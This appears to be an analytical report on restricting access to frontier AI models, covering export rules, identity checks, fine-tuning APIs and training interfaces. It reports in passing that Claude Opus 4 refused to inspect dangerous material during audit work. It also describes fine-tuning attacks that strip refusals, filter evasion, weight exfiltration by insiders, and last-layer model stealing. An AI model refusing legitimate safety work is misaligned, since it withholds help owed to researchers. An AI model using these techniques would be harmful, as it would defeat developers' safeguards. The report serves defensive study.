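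Knowing which organisation a user works for does not always settle whether they should have access. In early June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, and Anthropic did so at once. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. US officials were concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in China. SK Telecom denied having ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. Everyone agreed on who the customer was, so a better login system would not have resolved the disagreement over whether its owner made it unsuitable.

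On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

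### Whether remote access is an export

Users of Fable 5 send text to a server and get text back, but never receive the model itself. The order therefore depended on the government's contested reading of export law, in which letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under that reading, a foreign customer could need a licence to fine-tune a model even if its weights never leave the United States. If the reading is wrong, an owner who keeps the weights on American servers can serve foreign customers largely outside export control.

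Commerce did not publish its letter, so this account of its legal case relies on lawyers' descriptions. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations let it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will benefit. Commerce has often sent these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to chip exporters. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply within Anthropic's own offices.

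The government's position makes some practical sense. A foreign intelligence service trying to break into a computer system gets much the same help from a hosted model as from a copy on its own machines. Mayer Brown accepts that the claimed risk has a factual basis in the models' reported hacking abilities.

The legal objections are nonetheless substantial. Commerce's own export bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, and cloud companies have built their businesses around them. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The order also applied to every foreigner in the world, whereas the military-intelligence rule concerns particular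 countries, such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented, although letters of this type have been issued before.

Critics also point to the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would expressly give Commerce this power by adding remote access to the activities that the 2018 law controls. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). They argue that Congress would not need to grant the power if Commerce already had it. This supports their view but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt. Senator McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the existing law does not "explicitly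 address" remote access. On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about the law as it stands, mainly because of the three opinions.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network, including a cloud service, where the Commerce Secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk. The definition doesn't distinguish between sending prompts and running a training job, so it could also cover fine-tuning customers. It includes access on a "negligent basis", so ignorance might be a weak defence for a host that never asked who its customers were, at least outside criminal cases. The bill doesn't change the level of intent required in criminal cases.

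No court has decided the question. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington in June to have the order set aside, because the shutdown had cut off its developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The bill has not become law either. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as with the Senate Banking Committee.

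### What a credential proves

To use or train a model, a program sends the server a credential, such as a password, a secret key or a temporary token. The server can check whether the credential is valid, but not who is using it. The rules in the 2026 cases were about people and organisations, and enforcing each kind of rule requires evidence that a credential does not contain.

| What the rule is about | Case in 2026 | Evidence that could settle it |
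|---|---|---|
| A particular person | The contractor's worker | Photo identity document, compared with a live picture |
| An employer | The institutions in Annex A | The employer's staff records |
| Nationality | The order of 12 June | Passport, and sometimes immigration status |
| The employer's owner | SK Telecom | Company records, and a political judgement |

Someone has to collect this evidence, link it to the credential and keep the link up to date as people change jobs or lend out their passwords. Attestation does not help, because it identifies machines and code, not the people using them. Several other checks can help establish who is using an account, at varying cost.

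### Checking identity documents

Anthropic already checks the identity of some of its users. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes a process, run by the company Persona, in which a person presents a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to open an account under a false name, and they give the model's owner someone to hold responsible afterwards.

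Anthropic's identity checks would not necessarily have satisfied the June order. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which American states issue to foreigners as well as citizens. Even a foreign passport does not establish that its holder is a foreign person under US export rules, because those rules generally exclude permanent residents from that category. The checks also do not establish who employs someone. Anthropic sensibly refuses employee badges as identification, because they are easy to forge and hard for an outsider to verify, so the information for a rule about employers has to come from the employer.

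An identity check probably wouldn't have helped in the April case, because the contractor's worker could have passed it with a real passport and selfie before letting the others in. A check at sign-up can confirm who opened the account, but it can't show who is using it later. Repeating the check more often helps a little but inconveniences users.

Identity checks also burden honest users. Anthropic lists blurred photos, expired documents and technical faults among the reasons verification fails, and people who run out of attempts have to contact the company. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them went through verification and only 1% were wrongly rejected, a million people would need help. Persona also collects a large number of identity documents and images of faces, which are worth stealing. A fine-tuning service with a few hundred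 business customers can check each one much more carefully than a public chatbot can check its users.

### Credentials tied to a device, and grants that expire

Anyone who sees a password or an ordinary secret key can copy it. A device-bound credential avoids this by keeping a private key inside a chip in a laptop or a plug-in security key. At each login, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature. The private key never leaves the chip, so a user cannot paste it into a forum, and a thief who breaks into a mailbox will not find it.

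Binding credentials to a device is probably the best defence against stolen credentials, but it is weaker against a user who wants to share access. That user can still log in and let someone else use the machine, or pass other people's requests through it. This takes continuing effort and leaves all the activity on one device, where it is easier to notice. The company has to buy the devices, replace lost ones and provide a way back in for people who are locked out. Attackers will exploit that recovery process if a phone call to the help desk is enough to register a new device. Fine-tuning is harder to protect this way because scripts on a server often start the training jobs with no employee present. The owner then has to bind the credential to the server, and knows which machine sent the job but not who wrote the script.

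Expiry limits the damage if the wrong person gets access. The login session might expire after an hour, and the underlying grant might expire when the project ends. The forum group reportedly used Mythos for two weeks. With one-hour sessions, a copied session token would have stopped working the same day, though a cooperative insider could have kept renewing the session. Ending the grant when the contractor's assignment finished would have cut off the insider too.

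Short sessions suit quick questions better than training jobs that run for several days. A long job needs a way to renew its permission without a person, which makes the service that issues renewals an attractive target for attackers. Jobs can also fail when that service goes down. Even after permission to fine-tune expires, an impostor could keep using a custom model that has already been trained. The owner should therefore set an end date for using the custom model as well as for training it.

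### Limits on contractors

To restrict delegation, a model owner can use a contract that requires approval for every subcontractor and prompt notice when staff leave. The owner can also give each outside worker a separate account limited to named models, and have the work done on machines the owner manages. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* begins its advice with the same idea, the principle of least privilege, which says that third parties should get only the access their task requires.

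Individual accounts let the owner remove one person without disrupting a whole company, but they also require it to keep track of people it does not employ. With thousands of users at dozens of partners, the owner will depend on those partners to report who has left, and some will forget. Partners may also resist, since a bank that uses an outside firm for its security work would need an AI company's permission to keep using that firm.

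Outside evaluators do valuable work that owners would lose by using fewer contractors. Several private organisations, along with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Moving evaluators onto the owner's machines keeps most of that benefit but makes their work slower and less independent, because the owner can watch what they try. The case for strict limits is stronger for fine-tuning, because a contractor who trains a model can leave behind a changed version that other people keep using.

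### Logs and what they cost customers

Logs cannot stop a first intrusion, but they can shorten it. A contractor's account should attract attention if it is suddenly active from four cities or calls a model outside its assignment. In its April statement, Anthropic referred to a report of unauthorised access but did not say whether its own monitoring had noticed anything. According to Bloomberg's source, the group avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Monitoring only for harmful requests would miss unauthorised users like these.

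Customers often object to logs because they can contain confidential work. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data, and it acknowledged that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". In September 2026 it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a combination of automated misuse monitoring and zero data retention. The arrangement should appeal to hospitals and law firms, but it presumably leaves investigators with fewer records if a problem comes to light a month later.

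However, an owner mostly does not need the content to find out who is behind an account. The time, device, network address and model name reveal a lot about whether the right person is using a credential, and they are much less sensitive than a patient's notes. A fine-tuning service could keep these details for a year and delete the training data when the job ends. It should also record which account started each job and which custom model the job produced. If the owner later discovers that an intruder used a credential, it can find every model the intruder trained and switch it off.

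## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: what permitted customers can teach a model

An owner who knows who its customers are and keeps the weights from them can still end up hosting a model that does things the owner forbids. The best-studied example is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. Customers never had access to the weights, but researchers with ordinary accounts used the service to train models that had refused harmful requests to answer them.

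### From a training file to a private model

A customer starts with a text file in which each line holds one example, usually a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file and chooses a base model and a training method, and OpenAI runs the job. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it charged $25 per million training tokens, according to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), so a small job with 50 examples of 400 tokens each, run through the model three times, would have cost $1.50.

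When the job ends, the customer gets a name for calling the model but no model file, as on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so the customer can go back to an earlier version if the model has begun to memorise the examples. The customer can use these checkpoints only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI told customers in a 2024 announcement that tuned models remain "entirely under your control", but customers have that control only while OpenAI keeps the models running.

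*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three checks that providers already use: filtering the training data for harmful content, testing the tuned model, and moderating prompts and answers once the model is in use. OpenAI has published some details of the second check. After each fine-tuning job, it tests the model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence, self-harm instructions and advice on committing illegal acts. It blocks deployment if the number of failed answers in any category exceeds that category's threshold, and tells the customer which categories failed. This helps customers repair models they made unsafe by accident, but it also helps malicious customers learn how much harmful behavior the tests allow.

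### Ten examples for twenty cents

The first well-known evidence that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards came from researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public service and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises three experiments.

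In the first, the researchers trained both models on 10 openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Afterwards, both models answered most harmful requests, including requests for malware, even though the examples had not covered those tasks. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the models nothing new and had mainly removed their tendency to refuse. An owner therefore cannot count on finding dangerous knowledge in a customer's file, because the model may already have it.

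The second experiment used examples that trained the model to follow instructions more readily. The examples were not openly harmful, and moderation tools did not flag them, but between 10 and 100 were enough to make the model answer a broad range of harmful requests.

In the third experiment, the researchers used popular, entirely harmless datasets. The safeguards still weakened, though less than in the other two. This result applies to far more customers than the first two, since a company that tunes a model on its own support conversations could unintentionally make it easier to misuse.

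These results are three years old, and OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on 23 October 2026, but the problem has persisted. In 2025, Egler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and got eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning past OpenAI's existing defences, including one method from the original study.

Stanford HAI argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer in risk to open models than policymakers assume. This is right about what a customer can make the model do, but it understates what the owner can still do afterwards. OpenAI can switch off a harmful tuned model, close the account and improve its checks for the next job, whereas Meta can't do any of this for a copy of Llama on someone else's computer.

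### Why a stricter filter is not enough

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that making the content filter stricter cannot solve the problem, however good the filter becomes.

Their argument concerns any check that examines samples one at a time, which they call pointwise detection. A sample may be a single training example or, after tuning, a single prompt and its answer. A customer can get past such a check by assembling a dataset in which every example is harmless and the harmful information lies only in the pattern across them. The examples also resemble answers that the model gave before tuning, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject much of ordinary customers' data.

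Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's service. Their fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, even though each training example and each later prompt and answer looked innocent on its own. The researchers also built a stronger monitoring system, which caught other known fine-tuning attacks but missed theirs.

Choosing the right option from a short list is much easier than writing out usable instructions. The experiment therefore proves that dangerous knowledge can get past pointwise checks, which examine one sample at a time, but it is weaker evidence about how much can get past them, or how conveniently. It also doesn't show whether a check on the whole job would do better. Filters are still worth having against people who make no effort to hide what they are doing, as in the ten-example experiment.

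### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues built a check of that kind. They gave an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the complete training file and to the model before and after tuning. The agent could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole file, and compare both versions' answers to the same question. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts, or rewrite the test to suit what it had noticed in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

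The rewriting mattered because some harmful models behave well under normal questioning and misbehave only when prompted in a particular way. In sample outputs published by Egler and colleagues, one tuned model gave harmful answers to 4% of the standard prompts, but to 57% after the agent adapted them using a clue from the training file. A provider that asked every tuned model the same fixed questions would have passed this one.

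The researchers ran the audit agent 20 times on each of 13 jobs, eight of them attacks and five harmless. The table shows how often the agent caught the attacks at two false-alarm rates on the harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
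| Training data, both models and the adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Auditing the data and the model together clearly works better than auditing either alone, which supports auditing whole jobs. However, the headline detection rate of 56.2% is less reliable than it looks. It assumes a 1% false-alarm rate, which here means a single false alarm, because the test included only 100 audits of harmless jobs (five jobs, audited 20 times each). When the researchers allowed no false alarms, one high score on one harmless job meant that the same configuration caught only 10 of the 160 attack audits (6.2%) instead of 90. The configuration without summaries or code still caught 45.3%. A trial with hundreds of different harmless jobs would give a much more reliable figure.

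False alarms would also be a burden. If a service received 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious, the agent would flag about 100 honest jobs and five or six malicious ones at the rates Egler and colleagues measured. The provider could not reasonably block all of those customers automatically, but it could have staff review the flagged jobs.

Some of the alarms were partly justified. Harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, as the Stanford-linked study found, and the agent sometimes detected real weaknesses in tuned models that the researchers had labelled benign. These are false alarms if the owner only wants to catch attackers, but an owner who cares about what the model will do for its users would want to know about them.

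The eight attacks did not include the one Davies and colleagues devised, so the agent's performance against it is untested. Egler and colleagues also consider how attackers might adapt, for example by adding documents to the training file to distract the auditor. They chose Sonnet as the auditor because the safeguards of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, made it refuse to engage with some of the dangerous material it would have had to inspect. Cost may also be an obstacle, since an agent that takes dozens of steps could easily cost more than a $1.50 training job.

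Other defences change the training. A provider can mix safety examples into the customer's data, remove suspicious examples before training, or suppress internal patterns associated with unwanted behaviour while the model learns. These defences work within the provider's service, unlike methods that make the weights resist tuning. They may reduce the damage from accidental weakening without anyone deciding whether a customer is malicious.

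### Approving customers first

A provider can also decide who may tune a model before seeing any of their data. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available on Foundry, its platform for AI models, but only to customers it approves. Google has restricted access in a similar way. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from June 2026, a customer asked Google to add their project to the list of those allowed to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because the console offered them only older models. Microsoft's announcement emphasised compliance and service guarantees, and neither company presented the restriction as a defence against harmful tuning. Providers often limit a new feature because they lack the capacity to offer it to everyone.

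Approval makes some attacks harder. The ten-example experiment needed only an account and a few cents, whereas an applicant for GPT-5 tuning must pass a review and would lose access if Microsoft caught the attack. Approval also makes an uncertain alarm more useful, because the provider can ask a known company to explain an odd dataset. It does not help when someone else uses an approved customer's credentials or when an honest customer weakens a model by accident, so the provider still needs to test the models its customers produce.

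### The service closes

OpenAI is ending self-service tuning in three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

| Date | Who can no longer start training jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI attributed the closure to lack of demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email telling developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that the company was therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI did not mention safety, and the findings of Davies and colleagues had been public for more than a year, so the closure should not be read as a response to their work.

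The explanation is plausible, though OpenAI's own choices probably contributed to the decline. By 2026 its guide listed only three models for supervised tuning, all versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. A company choosing between a tuned GPT-4.1 and an untuned GPT-5.5 might well choose GPT-5.5, even if a tuned version of it would have been best. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed instead that OpenAI needed the computing power for something else. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users.

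Models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, so the closure prevents new harmful models but doesn't remove those already trained. Retiring a base model also affects honest customers, who lose every version they tuned from it and have no file to move elsewhere. OpenAI was due to remove tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. Customers still have their training data, but they have to pay to train another model and test it again. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which its guide recommends for testing tuned models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before the last training jobs.

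### The same models at Microsoft

OpenAI's dates apply only to its own platform. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and has kept tuning open for longer. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft's Foundry would be the only place to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from April. Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to move their training data to Foundry and keep using their existing code. New customers had until 31 March to sign up.

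Microsoft first promised existing customers GPT-4o training until about the end of September 2026. Under its later retirement schedule, they can train until at least 1 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 1 October 2027. Under the same schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, three months after OpenAI's own service closes, and new customers could train it until the base model retired on 14 October 2026. Going by those dates, an organisation that OpenAI turned away on 7 May would have had another five months to start tuning GPT-4.1 through Microsoft.

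This does no harm if OpenAI stopped for the reason it gave, since customers who still want tuning can buy it from Microsoft. It would be a serious gap if the aim had been to stop people from weakening a particular model, because a determined customer could have taken the same file to Microsoft. In April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI began its wind-down, Microsoft (2026) was expanding tuning of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to more than 13 regions.

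An owner who wants to restrict tuning must therefore put the restriction in its agreement with every host that offers the model. The hosts need the same tests for tuned models, or attackers will choose the host with the weakest tests. They also need a way to tell each other about banned customers, which raises privacy and competition questions that a single company does not face. An owner who sells through one host avoids this work but gives up customers committed to another cloud.

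### Who offers tuning of their strongest models

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the fine-tuning services of eight leading developers. Its findings and the companies' later announcements show roughly how the three largest American developers of closed models changed their services over the following year.

| Developer | Models open to tuning in November 2025 | Models open to tuning in late 2026 |
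|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | On its own service, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for existing customers; at Microsoft, also GPT-5 with approval |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and four smaller models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude on Amazon Bedrock, as of May |

Google was the exception in 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was then its flagship. In November 2026 it released several Gemini 4 models. Their entries in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe many features in detail but do not mention tuning. On 20 November, ten days after the first of these releases, Google made tuning of the older Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Google seems to add tuning some time after it releases a model, so it may still do so for Gemini 4.

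Anthropic has been the most restrictive of the three. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability of tuning for Haiku, the smallest model in its family. Bedrock was then the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no other Claude model open to tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Bedrock still offered Claude tuning, but did not mention a larger model.

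Therefore, none of the three appears to let any paying customer tune its strongest model at the end of 2026. Whatever the companies' reasons, this limits the harm a malicious customer can do, since an older or smaller model without safeguards is usually less dangerous than the strongest one would be. It also shuts out customers with good reasons to adapt a strong model. Amazon has done more to attract them by offering early checkpoints through Nova Forge, and Microsoft now tunes its own MAI models for large companies, which apply through their account teams. One telecoms customer reports on Microsoft's sales page that its tuned version of a small MAI model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at routine 5G network analysis and cost a fiftieth as much. If independent tests confirm such results, they cast doubt on the idea that better base models have made tuning unnecessary.

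According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the full weights of their strongest models, without safeguards designed to survive tampering. Anyone with enough computing power can tune those models without a filter, safety test or application form. The checks on hosted tuning therefore matter most for capabilities that only the closed models have.

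## Tinker and Cortex Training: custom training without handling the weights

A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service supplies examples and a few settings, and OpenAI chooses the training algorithm. That is enough to teach a model a format, but a team that wants to try a new training method has to write its own training program. That program normally runs on a machine with access to the weights, so one extra line of code can save a copy of them.

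The AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The customer writes the training loop, which selects the data, defines the loss and determines when training stops, and runs it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Whenever the loop requires a computation from the model, it sends a request to Thinking Machines' servers, which do the computation and return the result. Cortex Training, which the cloud data company Snowflake offers in public preview, divides the work in the same way.

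An owner with secret weights could use this division as a security boundary. It would need to examine only a short list of calls and what each returns, rather than every program its customers write.

### One loop, call by call

Snowflake's *Own Your Intelligence* works through a job for Northwind Supply, a fictional distributor that wants a model to make reorder decisions and explain them in its house style. Northwind trains a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 200 past decisions. An administrator first creates a role for the job and an access token that works only for that role and expires after a day. The loop runs in an online notebook, while Snowflake uses four GPUs for training and four for generating text. The loop relies on four calls:

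1. **`forward_backward`** has the same name in Tinker. The notebook sends four examples, converted to token numbers. The host runs the forward and backward passes and holds on to the gradients. The notebook receives the loss and, in services of this type, the log probability of each target token.
2. **`step`** corresponds to Tinker's `optim_step`. The notebook sends settings such as the learning rate, here 0.0001. The host updates the adapter and confirms that it has done so.
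3. **`weight_sync`** copies the new weights from the training GPUs to the generating GPUs. Both sets belong to the host, so only the order and a confirmation cross the boundary. Tinker's nearest equivalent, `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client`, saves the weights on the host and gives the customer a way to send prompts to the new version.
4. **`generate`** corresponds to Tinker's `sample`. A prompt goes in and text comes out.

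Northwind's job repeats the first two calls 60 times and uses the other two only to test the result. A reinforcement learning loop uses all four throughout, because the model learns from its own answers.

Very little data leaves the host. One step of the Northwind job covers at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tokens. At four bytes each, their log probabilities take up at most 16 kilobytes per step, or just under one megabyte for the whole job. By comparison, the base model, with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, is about 16 gigabytes.

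Customers can write their own loss functions without running code on the machines that hold the weights. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, describes how this works in its version of Tinker's `forward_backward_custom`. The host runs the forward pass and sends the log probabilities to the customer. The customer's computer calculates the loss, works out how it would change with each log probability, and sends those gradients back. The host then backpropagates them through the rest of the model.

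Snowflake's *Arctic RL* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which developers add new loss functions to the backend that controls the GPUs. A loss function running there could copy the weights, which is harmless for public models but means that the owner of secret weights would have to review each function before it runs.

The owner would also have to limit what the calls return. Tinker's *TrainingClient* reference lists gradients among the results of `forward_backward`. The gradient for an adapter's B matrix is ȳ(Ax)ᵀ, which depends on x and ȳ, values from inside the base model. A customer who downloaded the adapter after every step could learn some of the same information, because the difference between successive files reflects the gradient.

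### One base model for many customers

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* overview lists only LoRA training, which makes the service much easier to share among customers. The frozen matrix W₀ is the same for everyone, so a server can put many customers' tokens through it together and then add each customer's small correction, BAx.

By Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3, 100 customers doing full fine-tuning would need 100 separate models, which take up 35 terabytes. With LoRA, the same customers would need one model and 100 adapters, which take up about 354 gigabytes. But competitors' data and adapters then share a machine, so the host must keep them apart.

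Cortex Training also offers full fine-tuning, which requires a separate copy of the model for each customer. Snowflake keeps those copies in its own environment.

### Mostly public models so far

Both services mainly train open-weight models such as Qwen, and Tinker even lets customers download their trained weights and use them elsewhere. Attackers have therefore had little reason to try to steal weights through either service, and the design has not been shown to protect secret ones. The services do show that the interface is practical. ResolveAI, a company that builds agents for fixing software failures, reports in Snowflake's announcement that it runs Cortex jobs on hundreds of GPUs and sometimes more than a thousand.

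Alibaba's closed Qwen models come closer to a commercial test. Alibaba has licensed Fireworks to host Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose weights it has not published. Fireworks offers training on it in limited availability and does not let customers export the weights, so tuned versions run only on Fireworks. Fireworks' *Qwen3.6 Plus* page lists LoRA as the training method for the previous version. Alibaba still has to trust Fireworks, which holds the weights in readable form.

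### A developer's own researchers

The interface could make a bigger difference inside the companies that build models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker, guessed in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do it with scripts on machines that can read the weights. It pointed out that such a researcher could save a copy of the weights and move it out in pieces. The pieces might not attract attention, because AI research produces large files anyway. A researcher or AI agent with access only to the training calls would first have to break into the servers behind them.

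The 90% figure is an informed guess, but the argument holds even if it is not exact. If most fine-tuning research can run through a few calls, a developer can withdraw direct access to the weights from most of the people who now have it. Some engineers would keep that access to maintain the servers. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to model weights, and this rule is much easier to apply to a small server team than to a research department.

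Training calls would also suit the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves because the enclaves run only signed code. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers could run experiments that nobody had fully reviewed. A developer could therefore sign each release of the training server, while researchers freely rewrote their training loops.

### Research that needs more than the calls

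Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to work out how it reaches its answers. Returning activations freely would reveal the weights. If a layer computes y = Wx on 4,096-dimensional inputs, someone with 4,096 linearly independent inputs and the matching outputs could solve for every weight in W. The host could run approved analyses and return summaries, but this would hamper exploratory work, where researchers often don't know in advance which numbers will matter. Redwood accepts that interpretability needs detailed access to the strongest models.

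New architectures are also a problem, because testing a new kind of layer means changing the code that the host runs. Redwood argues that research on pre-training, optimisers and computing performance can use small models or early checkpoints, and much architecture research should be able to do the same. But some faults appear only at full size, and an early checkpoint of a large model can still be valuable enough to protect, as with Amazon's Nova Forge. Redwood also thinks that research on quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, may require the final model.

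Low-level debugging is even harder to do from outside. Baseten, which runs a Tinker-compatible service, returns the average loss and the overall size of the gradient after each update. If the loss suddenly becomes infinite after 9,000 steps, these figures may show when the trouble began. But finding the faulty layer may require reading the values inside the model, which again requires direct access.

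Redwood considers the change worthwhile even if a tenth of researchers keep direct access, since the developer could watch those few more closely. It was less sure about speed, because every call crosses the network. Snowflake's experience with Arctic RL, where the researcher's program sends calls from a machine without GPUs, suggests that the calls need not be a serious bottleneck. Snowflake used it to cut one of its own training jobs from about five days to 36 hours. Much of the saving came from removing repeated computation, however, so the result doesn't measure how much the calls slow training.

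### What output scores reveal

A customer who never goes beyond the permitted calls can still learn something about the weights from the answers. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It calculates the scores by multiplying a hidden vector g by a fixed matrix W:

z = Wg

The length of g is the model's hidden width, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W, so the lists span at most 4,096 dimensions.

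A model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two shows why this matters. The score lists for two different prompts will normally point in different directions, and every later list will then equal a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. Anyone who collects enough lists can see that they span only two dimensions and infer that the model's width is two.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this against commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They sent a model more random prompts than its width and stacked the score lists in a table. They applied singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extends in each independent direction. The measurements drop sharply once the number of directions passes the width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The table also gives W, apart from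 an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover the log probabilities of all tokens by pushing different ones into the top few and correcting for the bias. They extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would have cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction of the last layers in advance. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

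In the LLaMA example, the last layer holds 4,096 × 32,000 = 131 million weights, about 2% of the model's 7 billion. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives a possible explanation for why the attack has not gone deeper, which is that different sets of weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs. In Khilar's toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix could vary without changing any answer, so no number of queries could recover them. However, the inputs to that network varied in only eight directions, which left most of the matrix unused. A large model with more varied inputs may have fewer weights that can vary this way, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem.

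Random noise is a poor way to hide the width. Khilar added noise as large as the scores and could still recover the correct width, although the recovered weights became less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores to spoil the width estimate while keeping the model useful. Protecting the last layer may not hide everything, because *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found related structure in scores across sequences of tokens.

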